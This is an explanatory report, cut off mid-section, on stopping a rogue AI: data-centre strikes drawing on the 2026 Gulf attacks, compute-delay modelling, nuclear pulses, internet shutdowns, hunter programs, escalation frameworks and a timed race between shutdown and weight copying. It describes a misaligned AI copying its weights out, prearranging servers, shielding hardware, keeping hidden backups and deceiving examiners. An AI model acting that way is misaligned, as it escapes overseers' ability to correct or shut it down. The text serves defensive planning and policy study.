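AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers lost rented servers, storage and databases. Three large banks and two payment companies reported outages, and Careem, a taxi and food delivery app widely used in the UAE, stopped working.

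The backup system failed because it was designed for accidents, which rarely affect two buildings at once. If accidents independently disabled each zone on one day in a thousand, two given zones would fail on the same day about once in a million days. A military campaign attacks both zones together because they are in the same country and belong to the same company.

AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in Europe, the United States or Asia. Some could not legally do so, because governments often require banks, hospitals and public agencies to keep their data inside the country. These customers had to wait for the local sites to recover.

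Iran hit the Bahrain site again within weeks, and a further strike in early April put several zones completely out of action. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that month that AWS expected repairs to take several months. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reported that Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, and that Amazon had moved its operations out in early April.

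On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline too. The company was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or, as Haranas reports, data they could still copy out.

### What the strikes imply for an AI system

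A few drones put large commercial data centres out of service for more than half a year, and one of those sites did not take a direct hit. This supports the claim that data centres are fragile, but the damage explains only part of the delay. Tom's Hardware points out that starting repairs was risky while the war might resume, and that a chip shortage could slow them further.

The strikes are much less encouraging as evidence that destroying buildings can stop software. Most customers' services survived because their data was also stored elsewhere. A commercial model's weights are also data, and copies are normally kept in several regions. An operator that lost one site would start the model at another, as the banks' suppliers tried to do with their services.

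But a model also needs free accelerators. A bank can restore its records on ordinary servers, which are easy to rent, while accelerators are scarce. A model that filled a gigawatt site could not resume at the same scale elsewhere unless its operator cancelled other work. Destroying a very large site would therefore remove much of a system's capacity to do work.

Customers have copied data out of damaged sites. Likewise, a strike that left part of a building working and connected to the network would not stop the model's weights from being copied out. The operator might send them out to save them, unaware that the model was dangerous.

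These were general-purpose cloud sites, which Amazon opened in 2019 and 2022. They provide little evidence of how quickly a developer could replace a large AI campus, with its closely linked accelerators and specialised cooling.

### How long strikes would delay a rival state

A four-stage quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how far attacks on compute would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence.

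1. It sets a target for "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the computation doubles the effective compute of every chip.
2. It projects how much AI hardware each country will have. China starts with about 14% of the world total, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts smuggling, imports and remote access.
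3. It projects software progress, which itself depends on hardware because researchers need chips for experiments.
4. It removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | The largest sites, with 50% to 90% of national compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | Factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
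| Medium | Both at once | A similar peak, but later attacks remain useful |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

The delays range from roughly one to five years across the scenarios, but none exceeds three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

It may seem odd that destroying 90% of a country's compute achieves so little. Suppose the country's total doubles every year and its suppliers keep delivering new chips on schedule. If an attack destroys a fraction *f* of the total, the time needed to get back to the original level is:

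*years = log₂(1 + f)*

Destroying half of a country's compute sets it back 7 months, and destroying 90% sets it back 11 months. Destroying all of it sets the country back only a year, because it was about to add as much compute in the next 12 months as it had in total. The delay is shorter for a more distant goal. If superintelligence needs eight times the country's present compute, which it would otherwise have in three years, destroying 90% today delays superintelligence by less than two months.

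Attacks on the chip factories avoid this problem by stopping the growth. A few plants produce most of the world's advanced chips, and rebuilding them would take years. But the attack has to come before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs, when there is little evidence of danger to justify a war. By the time the evidence is clear, the chips are in place, and the attacker has to strike the data centres as well.

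There are also many targets, several dozen data centres and factories by the model's estimate, and destroying one could mean hitting several buildings. China would find this harder than the United States would, because it would have more sites to reach and is less able to strike far from home. Attacking the supply chain would also harm China itself, since it relies heavily on imported Nvidia chips.

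The defender could recover much of the loss by pooling the surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of what remains to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. If that developer had 20% of the nation's AI compute before the attack and spent 37% of its share on serving customers (the model's starting figure), its research used 12.6% of the national total. If a strike then destroyed four-fifths of the nation's compute, the developer would receive 18% of the original total, giving it over 40% more compute for research than before the attack.

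In the model, pooling nearly cancels the effect of the medium scenario. When the attacker hits only the supply chain, pooling can leave the leading project better off than if nobody had attacked.

### If the defender does not race on

These results depend on several assumptions, and the errors would not all point the same way.

| Assumption | Delay if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The defender pays to rebuild and keeps to its original schedule | Longer |
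| The government can quickly pool 90% of the surviving compute | Longer |
| Software keeps improving very quickly | Longer |
| The attacks destroy as much as the attacker planned | Shorter |

The first assumption matters most. Private companies pay for most data centres, and their investors and insurers would be reluctant to back expensive buildings that might be bombed. Unless the government intervened, construction would slow.

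The attacks in the Gulf seem to have disrupted building in one country without slowing the industry as a whole. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would use part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September 2026 that there was still no signed lease for OpenAI's expected 20% of the site. The war may not be the only reason. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and investors continued to back large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman. A superpower under attack at home would have fewer safe places to build, but far more reason to pay for rebuilding.

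Leaders might also choose to negotiate. Delaney argues that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for the United States to stop. In that case a strike's main effect would be the agreement that followed, which a model of hardware can't estimate. But a country that had lost data centres to a foreign attack might just as easily move its AI work into protected military sites and concentrate on the capabilities its attacker feared most. The attacker would have gained time, but careful safety research would be less likely.

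The assumption that the surviving chips could be pooled is optimistic, because they would be of different types, in different buildings and under different owners. Distributed training methods such as DiLoCo also remain unproven for frontier models. Software progress is the most uncertain input. The three-year limit depends on AI systems speeding up AI research so much that hardware losses soon matter less. If that doesn't happen, each destroyed chip is a greater loss.

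### Why a rogue system is a different target

The strike model measures how long an attack would delay a state in reaching a goal. Stopping a rogue AI requires that no usable copy survives, so damage that would set back a state may not be enough. For example, destroying 99.9% of a site with 66,000 eight-chip servers would end a state's training project there for now. But 66 servers would remain, and each one, if it were of the newest type, could hold a complete copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.

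In other ways a rogue AI is an easier opponent than a state. Unlike a state, it can't order new chip factories or take over a country's data centres by law, so it would have to steal or rent replacements for any servers destroyed in an attack. It also has no army to defend its servers, and nearly all the hardware it might use belongs to people who would switch it off if they knew what it was running.

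How useful force is therefore depends heavily on the host government. If it agrees that the system is dangerous, it can search its own territory, demand records from cloud companies and send engineers into the data centre. Missiles would then add almost nothing, unless people can't safely get inside. Force is most relevant when the host refuses to act, perhaps because it relies on the system, believes the system is under control, or suspects a trick by a rival. But a government that has just been bombed is unlikely to help look for the remaining copies. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, for example, a strike on a Chinese data centre would have lost the players the Chinese cooperation they wanted.

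An attack could also come too late. Weights can leave a site within minutes, but before attacking, a government would have to trace the system, agree that force was justified, and get weapons into position. If the AI or its operators noticed the preparations, they would have time to copy the weights elsewhere.

A strike also destroys evidence. Investigators can examine the servers and network equipment after an orderly shutdown to learn whether copies of the system left the building and where they went. An explosion and fire may destroy those records, and nobody could then be confident that the system was gone.

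A strike could still work against a system that was in one known building, had no copies elsewhere, and was protected by a government that refused to act. These conditions fit a state's secret project before release much better than an escaped commercial model.

### Consent and retaliation

A government can use force against a data centre on its own territory under its own laws, and it can invite another state to help. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which rival states would control together. By agreeing to such a switch, the states would settle the question of consent before a crisis, though each side would have to trust the other not to use it for commercial or military advantage.

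Attacking a data centre in another country without that country's consent is hard to justify under current law. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the stakes, but few governments have accepted their argument so far.

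The legal case would be stronger if an AI were already doing serious damage abroad and the host country did nothing. Some governments claim a right to attack armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and they might extend the claim to AI systems. Other states dispute the doctrine even for armed groups.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty about that risk. If so, other governments could insist that the country hosting a dangerous system regulate it or shut it down. Their argument is for regulation, and a country's failure to regulate would not by itself entitle anyone to bomb it.

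The greatest danger is retaliation by a nuclear power. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney thinks fear of escalation would discourage China from striking American soil. AI data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to delay one project could look like the start of a wider war. This is why the theory of MAIM strongly emphasises explaining each step in advance.

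The target might first respond by attacking data centres in return. Iranian state media presented the July strike in Bahrain as a reply to alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. After a later attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to an article by two Naval War College researchers for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The United States has the world's largest AI sites, so it would have the most to lose if attacks on data centres became normal.

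Other customers also use these data centres. In March, the companies that lost services included banks and a taxi app in a country that had not started the war. The staff inside a data centre are also civilians. Building AI sites away from cities would reduce deaths, but it would not protect customers who depend on the computing. Developers already plan about two-thirds of new American data centres in rural areas because energy is cheaper there.

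### Defending and burying data centres

A large data centre is hard to defend because it can't move and everyone knows where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence can protect an above-ground site from hypersonic missiles. Simpler weapons can also get through, as drones did at two sites in the UAE in March. Distance gives the United States and China some protection. According to the Modern War Institute article, sites inside their borders should be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks. The article still recommends that planners prepare for sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, because a few dozen huge campuses may come to support a large part of the economy.

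The UAE is changing its plans because of the war. In September, Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the government was reconsidering its 5-gigawatt campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original design put everything on a single ten-square-mile site. The new plan is a network of smaller, fortified sites, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

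Splitting the campus limits what one attack can achieve. If the UAE divided its 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity. Each site would still draw 500 megawatts, so it would remain easy to find. An attacker would need more weapons and more successful hits, and anyone trying to shut the system down peacefully would have more buildings to switch off.

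The UAE is also considering building facilities underground. In mid-November, il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) still described this as an idea that could include AI data centres and aviation fuel stores.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider burying data centres impractical for the largest AI projects. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Removing the heat would be a major engineering problem, and adding many more chips later would be extremely difficult. Rivals could sabotage the project during the years of construction, and spies or hackers could still get in afterwards. These objections are persuasive for a state in a hurry to build superintelligence, but weaker for a government that expects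 repeated attacks and is willing to accept slower growth.

They also apply only to very large sites, such as those used for frontier training. An ordinary basement or an old bunker could hold several eight-chip servers. A state that wanted to preserve one model, or a group hiding a stolen copy, would not need to bury a supercomputer. The easiest installations to bury are therefore the small ones, which are already the hardest to find.

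An underground site would protect a system from foreign attack, but its owner could still switch off the servers. If the owner lost control or refused to act, however, other states would have one fewer way to intervene. The agreements against fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would preserve the option of attack, but the UAE's experience gives governments a strong reason to refuse them.

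Satellites are another possible refuge. Computing in orbit started very small. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025, while running Kimi K3 on the ground took 32 of those chips. A large orbital data centre would need enormous solar panels, and radiators to shed heat, so governments could easily see and track it. Reaching it would be harder, because engineers could not unplug it in person and a missile strike would scatter debris that endangered other countries' satellites. The simplest way to isolate it would be to cut its radio links, which would leave the model running but unable to act on anything on Earth.

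## Measures against a system spread over unknown hardware

If nobody knows which machines a rogue AI is running on, defenders can't switch them off or attack the buildings that house them. They would have to disrupt everything the AI might be using, including networks, power lines and computers that billions of people need. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND studied such measures because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or cause as many problems as they solved.

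Vermeer examines three options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and programs that fight the rogue AI. He chooses them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He leaves out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which he thinks would be hard to scale up worldwide. He considers only an extreme emergency that threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

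### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high enough does no blast damage on the ground, but it can damage electronics over a wide area. It does this through a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which forms in four steps:

1. The explosion releases gamma rays, an extremely energetic form of light.
2. The gamma rays hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons out of the air molecules.
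3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off a powerful radio pulse.
4. On the ground, wires act as aerials and turn the pulse into a voltage.

Vermeer's main technical source is *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the American power grid. It explains that the fast part of the pulse often peaks within a few nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond. It also explains that the peak field on the ground depends little on the size of the weapon, contrary to a common belief, because the gamma rays make the air conduct electricity, which limits the field's strength.

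The standard benchmark for that peak is 50,000 volts per metre. For a short wire:

*voltage = field strength × length of the wire*

A wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic parts. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment on long cables is the most vulnerable.

A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field by 20 decibels, or tenfold, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in protection against static shocks, though how much this would help is hard to predict. Large data centres often have few windows and a lot of metal, so Vermeer thinks their computers may be especially well shielded. A pulse meant to destroy accelerators could do more harm to the electronics in ordinary homes and offices than to the accelerators.

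The power grid is more exposed because a slower part of the pulse, which lasts from a second to a few minutes, drives currents through its long lines. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, a 2020 report from a research institute that works with electricity companies, says the slow part alone could black out several states. The fast part could also damage electronics in substations, making power much harder to restore. In a separate assessment of the slow part, EPRI found no scenario in which the whole national grid collapsed.

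The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, an American military study group, believes EPRI's results underestimate the damage. EDTF (2019) argues that more protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, would fail than the tests suggest. It also objects that EPRI did not simulate explosions in the places that would produce the strongest fields.

This dispute matters less to a rogue AI than to the public. Most households have no backup power, while large data centres usually have generators. The pulse might damage the generators' controls, but somebody could protect those in advance. In an EPRI test, a shielded control unit that a Houston electricity company had developed for its substations withstood 50,000 volts per metre. An AI with time and money could pay for similar shielding around a few servers.

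Evidence from real explosions is old. The best-known case is Starfish Prime, a 1962 US test in which a nuclear weapon exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Some streetlights went out in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Modern electronics are very different, and Vermeer doubts that anyone could know how a pulse would affect them without setting one off.

### How many explosions it would take

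A pulse reaches everything within sight of the explosion. From a height of 100 kilometres, the horizon is about 1,100 kilometres away, so the pulse covers some 4 million square kilometres. The field is weak over most of that area, and Vermeer estimates that it exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. A higher explosion would cover more ground with a weaker field.

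| Area to cover strongly | Size | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 8 million km² | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million km² | 150 |
| All the world's land | 150 million km² | 1,500 |

The first two estimates are Vermeer's. The third extends the same arithmetic and is close to the number of nuclear warheads the United States keeps deployed. The explosions also could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the air, which has to recover before another pulse can form properly. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the early explosions would have some warning of the later ones.

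Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold for a HEMP attack to make sense:

1. The pulse damages enough of the equipment that the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can get them to the right places.
3. The attack does more harm to the AI than to people's ability to fight it.
4. Other nuclear powers do not respond with their own weapons.

The assumption about weapons is reasonable for a short list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But a government with such a list could usually cut off the data centres' power instead of using nuclear weapons, and do far less damage. An attack on hardware that nobody has located has to cover whole regions, so the number of weapons becomes a serious obstacle.

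Even if the attack worked as planned, the AI might recover faster than people did. It could have shielded robots or stored backups, while its opponents would have lost much of their power, communications and computing. A disconnected disk in a drawer is among the things a pulse is least likely to damage, and it could hold a full set of weights.

Retaliation is the hardest problem to solve during a crisis. To another nuclear power, missiles about to explode above its territory would look like the start of a nuclear war. To hold back, it would have to believe within minutes that the target was a computer program. Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option. The case against it looks even stronger when the hardware is unknown, because the attack would then need the most explosions over the most countries.

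### Three ways to disrupt the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading further and working together. It would not destroy existing copies. A shutdown would be difficult because the internet has no central switch, and its designers built it with many alternative paths so that it would survive the loss of any part. Vermeer considers interfering with its routing system, its name system and its physical connections.

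The routing system determines the path data takes across the internet, which consists of many separate networks run by companies, universities and governments. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer reach it. Facebook disappeared from the internet this way for about six hours in 2021, after a mistake by its own engineers.

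A small group of very large companies runs the backbone that connects the other networks. If they all withdrew their routing announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the American government could not simply order them to do it. Other networks' monitoring systems might also treat the change as a fault and reverse it. Vermeer thinks that even if the shutdown worked, a very capable AI could set up its own routes through smaller networks.

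American officials might find it easier to control the Domain Name System, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. It has 13 root servers at the top, run by 12 organisations. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the organisations run nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world and would have to shut down all of them.

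Shutting down the domain name system would also take effect slowly. Many other servers store recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. An AI could prepare by saving the numerical addresses it needs. A list of a million names and addresses would take a few tens of megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the model's weights. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem", so shutting it down might hinder people more than the AI.

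Physical disconnection would be harder for software to get around. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 sites called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. A few exchange points handle a disproportionate share of traffic, so losing the busiest ones and some groups of cables could disrupt most of the world's traffic.

Disconnecting the whole internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Many large companies also have private links that bypass the public exchange points, and satellites would keep working. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available. Even an orderly partial shutdown would need nearly every country to agree.

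### What a slow internet would still carry

These measures would be more likely to slow the internet than to stop it, and how much that helps depends on what the AI is trying to send. A single copy of Kimi K3 working non-stop writes about 40 megabytes of text a day, while its weights take up more than a terabyte. The table shows how long different tasks would take at three connection speeds. Its last column assumes that 93 home computers each hold one layer of K3, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them.

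| Speed of the connection | Sending 1 TB of weights | Sending a day's text | One token from K3 on 93 home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 9 hours | 18 minutes |

At 1 megabit per second, a large model could hardly copy itself elsewhere, but its existing copies could still exchange messages freely. Even at 10 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s modem, two copies could share everything they wrote. A model that depended on scattered home computers would be almost useless at that speed.

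An internet shutdown would therefore work best against a large model that had just escaped, or one without good hardware. It would be much less effective against an AI that already had a suitable server in each of several countries. A small model would also be harder to contain, because its weights take less time to send.

Officials would have the least evidence at the best time to act. They would have to accept enormous disruption to stop an AI that might be on only two or three servers. Banks, factories, emergency services, traffic systems and armed forces all depend on the internet, and few of them have practised working without it.

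Defenders also need telecommunications networks. If these were shut down, they would need another way to coordinate finding and removing the remaining copies of the AI. In one of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, according to Smith and colleagues, players thought the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications anyway. They wanted a separate, secure system ready before a crisis.

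A government could also try to cut off only its own country from the global internet. Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to isolate itself if every American backbone company withdrew its routes. This could keep out an AI that was entirely abroad. If there were already copies on both sides, the copies on each side would keep running separately, and investigators would lose contact with colleagues in other countries.

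### Programs that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three options, although nobody has built either of the two types of program he discusses. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

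Vermin would occupy whatever hardware they reached, so they would not need to recognise the AI. Large models are vulnerable to this because they need so much memory. An eight-chip B300 server running Kimi K3 has about a third of its memory free, so a program that took more than that would leave too little room for the model. It would also stop the server's owner from running anything else that large. A program that can take control of a server's memory can probably also switch the server off, which would be simpler and use less electricity.

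To keep up with a capable opponent, vermin would have to modify themselves as they spread. Ideally, their makers would include a kill switch to remove them afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as optional for that reason, and because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up. Without a switch, the vermin could remain out of control after the AI is stopped, though vermin that only waste computing power would be much less dangerous than the AI.

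Welchia, a self-spreading program released in 2003, is a small-scale precedent. It entered Windows computers through the same weakness as the harmful Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's security fix. But it produced so much traffic while looking for new computers that it slowed or disrupted many networks. Its author seems to have meant well, and the program was far simpler than anything that could fight an advanced AI.

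A hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent and still stay under human control, and these requirements may conflict. It might be too slow if a person had to approve each step, but if its makers let it break into computers and change its plans freely, it would have many of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous.

A hunter AI would have a large advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would have to steal or rent its hardware, while the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres. An AI with ten servers could face an opponent with tens of thousands. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control.

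More computing power would help a hunter AI find weaknesses and sort through evidence, but it would not guarantee access to the right machines. If the rogue AI had already repaired the weaknesses on its own servers, the hunter might not be able to get in. The hunter would also have to enter computers belonging to innocent people, some in countries that would regard the search as a cyberattack. A hunter that only analysed data for human investigators would avoid many of these problems, but it would be slower.

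### Matching the response to the danger

Vermeer's options are so drastic that officials would need some way to decide when to use them. Gruetzemacher starts from what an AI system needs to survive. He lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer if authorities shut them down:

1. data centres
2. networks
3. autonomous robots
4. production, such as factories
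5. power generation and distribution

An AI would need all five to operate globally, but it could survive in one place with only some of them. A single copy might need just a server and a generator. Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes by what it would take to stop them.

| Class | Limit on the response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disrupts one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
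| 1 | Restricts important infrastructure | Shutting down clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | Shuts down critical infrastructure over a wide area | Cutting off power and factories |

Disrupting the internet would be a Class 1 measure, and Gruetzemacher suggests that HEMP could be used for a Class 2 shutdown. He puts "countermeasure AI" in Class 0 but Vermeer's programs in Class 1. Class 1 seems the better fit for software that spreads through other people's computers.

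The response should also depend on whether the AI is working against people. If it is, Gruetzemacher recommends stepping up the measures deliberately and keeping each one until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. These are cheap to prepare and easy to reset, but a false alarm could be disastrous if the breakers controlled a whole country's power.

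To choose between classes, Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a measure only when the incident does about as much damage as the measure would. This rule is sensible for an incident that is not growing, but an AI that is still spreading is easiest to contain before it has done much damage. If officials waited until the losses justified cutting networks, there might already be too many copies for the cuts to work. They would therefore have to act on a forecast of the damage, which is much easier to dispute than damage already done.

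Class 2 has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong confirmation before anyone shuts down power over a wide area, since this would interrupt medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people. But he acknowledges that such confirmation is unlikely to arrive quickly. His framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, so officials can use it to rank their options but not to determine which class of incident they are facing.

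### Whether the step beyond one data centre is abrupt

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing just two or three data centres. He argues that an incident too big to stop by closing one probably involves AI systems working together or copies spread over many places. The step from closing one data centre to imposing wider restrictions is therefore likely to be "significantly discontinuous".

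This is plausible for an AI that has spread by itself, but a commercial model runs in several known facilities from the start. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 without having to close any data centres. The number of buildings hardly mattered, because one company could stop the models everywhere. If the models had interfered with the company's controls, the operators could still have switched off the servers at each site.

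The cost of closing known sites also rises gradually. At the rental prices used earlier, a day's computing at a site as large as Colossus 2 is worth about $114 million, so closing three such sites would cost about $342 million a day. The American economy produces more than $80 billion a day. If an internet shutdown stopped a tenth of that output, it would cost over 20 times as much as closing the three sites.

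More sites make it more likely that a copy has already escaped. If each site has an independent 2% chance of having leaked the weights before the shutdown, the chance that no copy has escaped falls gradually, from 98% with one site to 94% with three and 67% with 20.

The situation changes abruptly when defenders learn that at least one copy is on hardware they can't identify. Closing another known data centre would not stop that copy, so they would have to search for it or disrupt infrastructure that everyone shares. Gruetzemacher's claim is right about this step, but the step is from a complete list of facilities to an incomplete one, and a complete list can contain many buildings.

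His own framework allows for an intermediate response, since Class 1 includes closing particular clusters or cloud regions. The players in RAND's exercises similarly proposed isolating only the data centres that might be compromised. Even with the hardware's location known, such a response would be harder if the sites were in several countries and one government suddenly refused to act.

### Removing the AI after containing it

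Containment only has to stop the AI from operating freely, so a contained AI may still be running on an isolated network. If authorities restored the power and networks before what Gruetzemacher calls neutralisation, the AI could resume roughly where it left off.

After an accidental incident, operators may only need to remove whatever let the systems set one another off. They could then restart the systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers looked for remaining faults. A hostile AI would be harder to remove because it could try to deceive or persuade the people examining it.

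Gruetzemacher thinks Vermeer's programs would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because they can't quickly deprive an AI of power, chips or connections. Vermeer suggests the opposite order, in which the programs would attack first, internet restrictions would then limit what was left, and HEMP would be a last resort. The order matters because the measures interfere with one another. A hunter can't spread across an internet that has been shut down, and HEMP could wreck the computers used by the hunter and the investigators.

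Technicians could avoid this by cleaning up one region at a time. They would load the hunter onto an isolated part of the network, check the machines there, and reconnect that part only to others that had passed. This would be slow, and machines whose owners did not cooperate would have to stay disconnected, but nobody would have to release a self-spreading program worldwide.

No search could be certain of success. If there were 100 hidden copies and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all. Gruetzemacher says that keeping some of the restrictions permanently would be more reliable but extremely expensive. A government might turn the power back on but leave networks and home devices disconnected, or replace the hardware. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had already come close to destroying humanity.

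The longer the search took, the more harm the emergency measures themselves would do. Gruetzemacher warns that a few days without digital systems could break supply chains, and a long power cut would be worse. He recommends arranging food, medicine and backup power in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the public can survive it. These preparations could also make leaders too ready to act on a false alarm, but they would be useful in other disasters.

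Vermeer's main practical recommendation is for governments to plan together before a crisis. If they had already agreed what to do, each could act on its own territory, and the United States would have less reason to attempt a worldwide response alone. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before it was needed.

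## How the location of compute changes what each side does

A misaligned AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to hide, move or find protection. The location of its compute largely determines which of these it can do, and what its overseers and rival governments choose to do. Most published work on these choices concerns systems more capable than today's and assumes the AI has its own aims and can plan.

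### The race between shutdown and copying

If an AI starts copying its weights to another site, a shutdown comes soon enough only if:

*time to detect + locate + decide + act < time to copy + restart*

The times for both sides start when the copying begins. In the good case below, the AI is in its developer's own building behind a 100-megabit connection, and staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to alerts. In the bad case, the AI has a 10-gigabit connection. Noticing the intrusion takes 10 days, the median for companies, and tracing it takes four days, as it took OpenAI in July. The operator then waits for a court order.

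| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | 10 days |
| Locate | Already known | 4 days |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 3 days |
| Act | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| **Total for the overseers** | **40 minutes** | **17 days** |
| Copy 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Restart | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Total for the AI** | **23 hours** | **73 minutes** |

The five-minute figures, the court's three days and the hour for acting are assumptions. The hour for restarting is a guess based on Palisade's tests with a much smaller model.

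In the good case, the overseers have more than 22 hours to spare. In the bad case, they are over 300 times too slow. Detection alone then takes far longer than the escape, so only earlier detection or a slower connection would help, and a faster court would not.

If the good overseers had the fast connection, their 40 minutes would be longer than the 13 minutes needed for copying but shorter than the 73 minutes needed for copying and restarting. They would stop the AI before it ran anywhere else, but its weights would already have left, and somebody could start them later. To be sure that no usable copy survives, overseers have to stop the AI before the copying finishes.

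The 10-day figure for detection is not especially pessimistic. According to Ted Lieu's office, Anthropic reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face break-in and found three intrusions into outside companies dating back to April, so the earliest had gone undetected for about three months.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows how long the later steps can take. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company was disabling access late that evening, so complying took less than seven hours. That would be faster than a transfer over a 100-megabit connection but slower than one over a 10-gigabit connection. It is also a favourable example, because the company cooperated and only had to cut off its users, which is easier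 than stopping every instance. The government's deliberation had started earlier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw one of the models voluntarily.

Colgan and colleagues remark that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. This is plausible for agent software and small models, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a suitable server to move to. However, an AI could arrange for that server before it copied anything, which would let it choose when the race began.

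### Hiding, and the risk of waiting too long

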